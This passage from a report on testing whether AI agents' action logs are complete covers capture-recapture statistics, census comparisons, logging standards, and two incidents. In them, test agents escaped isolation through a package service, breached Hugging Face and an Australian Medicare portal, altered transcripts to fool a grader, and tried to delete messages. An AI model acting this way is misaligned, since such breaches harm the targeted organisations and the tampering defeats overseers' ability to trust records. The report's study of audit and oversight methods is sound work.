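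If a firm starts all its sessions at midnight and an outage follows immediately, the errors won't cancel out. Theodoro calculates that the estimate would then be too low by about 0.32 actions for every action telemetry lost. If telemetry lost 1,000 of the 40,000 actions in the running example, the estimate would be about 320 too low, more than the tolerance of 200.

The evidence is also limited because the live study used one test system, with one outage in each short run. Its agents were recordings, so they couldn't react to a failed call, and nobody tried to hide anything. In an earlier study, which Theodoro calls a weak test, agents were told how the count worked and asked to make it too low. They avoided the batch tool in about half of those runs but never found a new route around the logs.

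Theodoro is the only author and works on a commercial AI gateway, although the study used no code from it. An AI coding assistant wrote the software, analysis and text under Theodoro's direction. However, Theodoro registered the main tests in advance and published the code and data, so others can check the work.

### What censuses and other fields found

Census officials have used capture-recapture for much longer. After each US census, the Census Bureau surveys a sample of areas and matches the people it finds to the census records. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) explains that the bureau keeps the two operations separate, even making a new list of addresses for the survey, to support the assumption that they are independent.

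A census and a separate survey that checks its coverage can still miss the same people. *The future of census coverage surveys* (Wachter, 2008) compares the survey estimates with totals based on births, deaths, migration and Medicare enrolment. In 1990, the survey suggested that the census had missed a net 5.3 million people. Later checks attributed 3.6 million of those to errors in matching and processing, leaving 1.7 million. The totals from other records implied that the census had missed 4.7 million, so another 3 million were missing from both the census and the survey estimate. The original 5.3 million was fairly close to 4.7 million only because these two errors partly cancelled out.

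Wachter found about 2.5 million such people in 2000. In 1990 they included about 5.6% of African-American men but only 0.6% of women who were not African-American. People who are hard for a census to reach are usually hard for a survey to reach too, and only the outside records showed how many both had missed. Wachter also notes that matching and processing errors usually affect at least 1% or 2% of the population. Such errors would be too large for a log audit with a tolerance of 0.5%, though agent records should be much easier to match than people because they have exact identifiers.

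More recent figures agree better. For 2020, the survey estimated a net undercount of 0.24%, and the main estimate from outside records was 0.35%. But the outside estimates ranged from an overcount of 0.22% to an undercount of 1.21%, so the comparison is not a precise test of the method.

Binette and Steorts tested the method on records of potential victims of modern slavery. They took a list of known length, such as 94 people known to British local authorities, and estimated its length from how those people appeared on other organisations' lists. In eleven tests, the 95% intervals contained the true number 60% to 90% of the time, depending on which of four estimation methods they used, and all four gave low estimates on average. Binette and Steorts still found the results encouraging, partly because the lower limits were almost always below the true number. *On the unreliability of multiple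 systems estimation* (2021) uses simulated data to argue that the method is unsuitable for counting these victims.

Software engineers have used the overlap between reviewers' findings to estimate how many faults all the reviewers missed. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that this method, called capture-recapture, gives low estimates because its assumptions don't fully hold. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found no model accurate enough with fewer than four reviewers. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues reviewed the research in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* and found many evaluations of the method but a lack of experience using it in practice.

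### Whether the upper limit could replace a complete action list

A sampling audit's guarantee comes from the random draw, which the auditor controls. If the action list is complete, the risk limit holds whatever caused the omissions from the log. Capture-recapture doesn't need a complete list, but its accuracy depends on whether records disappeared in the way it assumes, which the auditor can't check from the data.

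Worst-case scoring, described earlier, needs an upper bound on the number of actions missing from the list. The upper end of Theodoro's interval would have worked well in the live study. It was at least as high as the true total in 270 of the 277 runs and fell short by at most five actions in the other seven. But the interval failed without warning in the simulated studies, so an auditor couldn't tell whether its upper end was safe to use in a particular firm.

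No statistical method can remove this problem without an extra assumption. In *Estimating the Number of Classes*, Mao and Lindsay (2007) study the related problem of estimating how many species a sample has missed. They prove that a 95% upper limit on the odds of missing a species must be infinite at least 95% of the time if it has to hold however rare some species are. Similarly, an agent could take thousands of extra actions that each had almost no chance of appearing in any record, and the data would look the same. *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes* makes the same point about capture-recapture and finds that only lower bounds are possible.

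An auditor can get a finite upper limit by assuming a maximum odds ratio. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) develops intervals of this general kind. They are wider than intervals that assume independence, and the paper acknowledges that the limits on dependence can be difficult to choose. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) derives similar bounds for several lists.

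In the running example, suppose the end state shows 24,000 actions, and 30 of them aren't among the 40,000 on the gateway's list. The auditor adds these 30 to the list and uses capture-recapture to estimate that about 20 more actions are in neither record. The table gives an upper limit for that number at 97.5% confidence, assuming actions go missing independently of one another. This uses half of the 5% risk limit, leaving 2.5% for checking the log.

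| Largest odds ratio assumed | Most actions missing from both records | Clean checks of the log needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent records) | 33 | About 880 |
| 2 | 63 | About 1,080 |
| 5 | 149 | About 2,900 |
| 7 | Over 200 | The log cannot pass |

The required sample more than triples between the first row and the third, and nothing in the two records shows which row is right. The odds ratio was below 1.3 in three quarters of Theodoro's live runs, but it was 12 in the earlier relay example. A firm would need good evidence about its own systems to defend a limit of 2 or even 5.

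Deliberate concealment is even harder to cover. If an agent pays for something through a private account that none of the records can show, no finite odds ratio accounts for the payment. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) proposes estimating only the part of a population that has some minimum chance of being observed. That would be a more honest claim about a log, but worst-case scoring needs a bound on all the actions.

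The upper limit therefore can't safely replace an independent bound on the number of actions. The comparison can still show that a log is bad. If 200 genuine actions appear in the end state but not in the log, the log fails and no estimate is needed. A high estimate is also a good reason to investigate, but a low one is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

An auditor who plans ahead could make the records independent. For example, the auditor could secretly choose random minutes during the month and keep a full network capture of each one. Whether an action falls in a chosen minute is then unrelated to whether the gateway lists it, so the share of captured actions missing from the gateway's list is a fair estimate of the share missing over the whole month. The estimate covers only the kinds of actions that a network capture records.

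## What incidents, deployed systems and rules show

In August 2026, investigators used a random sample to test whether their set of transcripts from real agents was complete. In July, agents run by OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the results. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it supplied computing credits and could remove non-public information from the report.

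The agents were taking a cybersecurity test that included some impossible tasks. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 agents joined the attack. The investigators could therefore compare each agent's transcript, which contained its actions and reasoning, with the messages stored in Artifactory.

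### How complete the transcripts were

OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for each one's author. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the author of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for authors the search had missed, the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

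Like the log audit described earlier, this check starts from a record outside the transcripts and looks for a matching entry. The investigators' first search missed half the authors that OpenAI later found. As with a log audit, such mistakes can't cause a bad set of records to pass.

In mid-August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, bringing the total to about 1,300. OpenAI had selected them with a simple search for test runs between July 7 and 13 that mentioned the message board's address. An AI agent then looked for the source of each message in a new sample of 100. It found the exact action that posted the message in 93 cases, only the likely author in six, and neither in one. METR concludes that the agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of it.

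A sample of 100 leaves a wide margin of error. At 95% confidence, finding one untraced author is compatible with up to 4.7% of messages coming from agents outside the dataset, and finding seven unlocated actions is compatible with up to about 13% of the activity being missing. Gaps that large would far exceed the 0.5% tolerance in the running example.

Many of the gaps appear to be accidental. Some transcripts ended too early. Others lost their latest entries when the agent's container, the isolated environment in which it ran, reset to an earlier state. According to a separate calculation, resets erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity. One agent posted two of the sampled messages during a period that a reset then erased, along with the agent's memory of it. The messages survived because Artifactory stored them separately, and the agent later reasoned about seeing messages it did not remember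 sending.

Like any audit that relies on an incomplete action list, the check can miss what the list omits. OpenAI selected the 1,196 transcripts because they mentioned the board, and the investigators sampled from the board, so an agent that joined the attack without using the board could be missing from both. The earlier transcripts, chosen for signs of the break-in, reduce this risk but don't remove it.

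Agents may also have changed the board. OpenAI copied its contents on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran Artifactory. METR found agents that tried to delete messages but none that succeeded, and considers it unlikely that they changed the record much. But it had no transcripts from July 19, when deletion had probably become much easier.

The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators had to estimate when each action happened. They based their estimates on moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example in a web server's reply. In about 139,000 checks, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was about nine hours off. Someone who matches actions partly by time could overlook a genuine entry if the estimate is off by several hours.

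Even with two records, the work was expensive. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on AI agents to search them and used about $400,000 in credits. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time.

### Altered transcripts

A transcript can contain an entry for every action and still be wrong. The investigators found clear evidence that agents had altered at least 96 of the 1,300 transcripts, or just over 7%. The true share is probably higher, because the AI classifier that searched for alterations missed several known cases. All the alterations they found were small tests that were easy to spot, and the investigators can't rule out subtler changes.

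They learned of the alterations only on their third visit, when they had the wider dataset and added a search for tampering. An earlier search for deception had missed the alterations.

The agents' motive is relevant to the economic models of concealment described earlier. They believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. They put considerable effort into defeating this check, although according to METR, OpenAI had not set one up. Whenever the investigators saw the agents reason about altering transcripts, the aim was to fool the grader, not people.

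The incident also supports keeping records where agents can't reach them. Agents often edited or deleted log files inside their own containers. This did not affect the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators, because a different mechanism produced those. The investigators found no agent that had successfully changed earlier entries in the real transcripts by July 13.

In its own technical report, published the same day, OpenAI said that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. But the investigators found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The two accounts conflict unless the graders and monitors use different records from those transcripts.

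OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, and almost all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. This excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The break-in could have given agents new ways to alter logs, and METR says it cannot rule out that they altered logs after July 13.

### Who noticed the break-in

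The dates in OpenAI's report show that Hugging Face recognised the attack before OpenAI did.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board, and let the test continue. |
| July 5 | After a second alert, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. They took the service offline and rebuilt it. |
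| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board on the rebuilt service. |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly disclosed a breach. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected its data. |
| July 19 | A new alert at OpenAI flagged activity on its internal systems. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach and informed Hugging Face. |

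Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, six days before OpenAI's alert. That alert concerned OpenAI's internal systems and at first had no apparent connection to Hugging Face. In this case, Hugging Face, the agents' target, was a better source of evidence about their activity than OpenAI, which was running them.

But it took evidence from both companies to establish what had happened. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the breach. Hugging Face's investigation had found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The two companies had been in contact on July 17 without making the connection.

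The task reference that Luitel proposes for matching records between companies might not have helped here, because the agents sent many requests through other services, which might not have passed it on. An auditor who relies on counterparties' records may therefore have to match them by less convenient details, such as a server name or a stolen password.

OpenAI also had its own evidence before the attack. Its staff knew about the first message board on June 27 and about the takeover of Artifactory on July 5. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not then recognise the significance of the agents' communication, a problem that a more complete log would not have solved.

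### Logs that nobody had read

On June 18, another internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It retrieved both public and non-public data, and OpenAI found out only through a later review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

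In the opinion article *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, Stone (2026) dates the discovery to August 11, 54 days after the break-in. OpenAI notified the Australian government 30 days later, on September 10.

OpenAI could discover the break-in this way only because it had recorded the run. The log contained enough to reveal what the agent had done, but apparently nobody had looked. A completeness audit is designed to find missing entries, so it would not detect this failure, because every action the auditor drew could have a correct entry. Reading runs at random would not have helped much. If one run in a billion contains a break-in, a random sample of 598 runs has less than a one-in-a-million chance of including one.

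Completeness also matters when investigators draw conclusions from the log. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the portal, that its review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. A review of an incomplete log could reach the same finding even if the agent had accessed them. There was other reassurance in this case, because the portal was separate from the systems that held patients' records, and the government also found no evidence of access to them.

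Services Australia, the counterparty in this case, was a much weaker source of evidence than Hugging Face had been. It learned of the break-in from an email that OpenAI sent to a public inbox for security reports. According to Information Age, staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. OpenAI sent the email 84 days after the break-in, so an auditor who needed the portal's own records would have depended on the agency still having them.

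Stone argues that AI companies hold almost all the evidence that an organisation affected by an incident needs, and that the law should require them to disclose such incidents. The amount of evidence is also a problem. Stone cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as describing petabytes of logs still to review.

In response to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI plans to have AI monitors read more of its logs. The company aims to cover every run in which a model has tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags a concern. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The plan also includes automated tests of security controls, but no test of whether the logs contain every action.

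### What laws and standards require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. After a postponement, this requirement applies from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. It would probably not have applied to either OpenAI incident, because both happened in internal tests.

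As Zhao points out, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system. A firm could record events automatically and still have no independent record to compare with its log. Dai and colleagues found no such record in any of the sixteen frameworks they examined, so many firms may end up in this position.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on more detailed guidance. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways for agents to prove their identity and obtain permission to act. An IETF working group adopted this draft and replaced it with its own version in September 2026. The new version is a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

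The draft requires tamper-evident audit records with seven minimum fields. API Evangelist, a website that follows standards for software interfaces, lists several pieces of information that a record must contain:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the person or system for whom it acts
- the resource it wants to use
- the decision to allow or refuse the request
- a correlation identifier, which links records of the same event
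- the security information behind the decision.

The correlation identifier would help an auditor most, because software could match every action if the gateway also stored the identifier. However, Zhao notes that the fields include the requested action but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a security guide, recommends that firms log those details.

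Kasselman and colleagues also require each agent to have exactly one identifier of its own, which would make an independent record better evidence of who acted. Many of OpenAI's research workloads had shared a single Artifactory credential, which would have made it harder to tell from the credential alone which agent had sent a request. But the July version leaves communication between tools out of scope, so a record could show an agent's request to a service but not what the service did next.

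The table compares these rules with the PCAOB's standard for sampling in financial audits, which already deals with omitted records.

| Rule | Recording | Integrity | Completeness | Independent record | Sampling test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Required | Not specified | No test required | Not required | None |
| IETF draft | Seven minimum fields | Records must be tamper-evident | No test required | Not required for checking the log | None |
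| PCAOB's AS 2315 | Not its subject | Not its subject | Auditors must allow for omitted items | Auditors start from a source that would include them | Yes |

Two other standards cover logging directly. ISO/IEC 24970 is about logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Neither can make completeness testable just by adding fields to the log, because the test requires comparing the log with another party's record. The drafts that Zhao could read in September 2026 specify what a system should record or make possible, but not which records would settle a claim.

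### Whether anyone has measured omission in deployed systems

Neither incident shows how often agents' logs omit actions. People know about the Hugging Face attack because its target noticed, and about the Medicare break-in because OpenAI had logged it. A completeness audit is meant to find actions missing from the log, but if the target didn't notice such an action, it would probably never become a known case. Both incidents also involve OpenAI, so they provide little evidence about other firms' logs.

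In the METR investigation, a little under 10% of the board's activity was missing from the transcripts, which is the closest thing to a measured omission rate. That figure comes from a cybersecurity test with frequent container resets, not from ordinary use. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, SWE-agent's saved logs omitted a similar share of tool calls, but the harness had rejected most of those calls, whereas agents had posted the messages missing from the METR transcripts. The gateway mentioned earlier silently lost data in production, but a single case doesn't give a rate for agents in general.

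A firm with an independent record could estimate its own rate of missing log entries from its audit sample. If 6 of 1,200 randomly chosen gateway actions have no log entry, the best estimate is 0.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 1.1%. Publishing these figures would also help other auditors plan their samples, since the expected rate of 0.1% in the sequential test above is only a guess.
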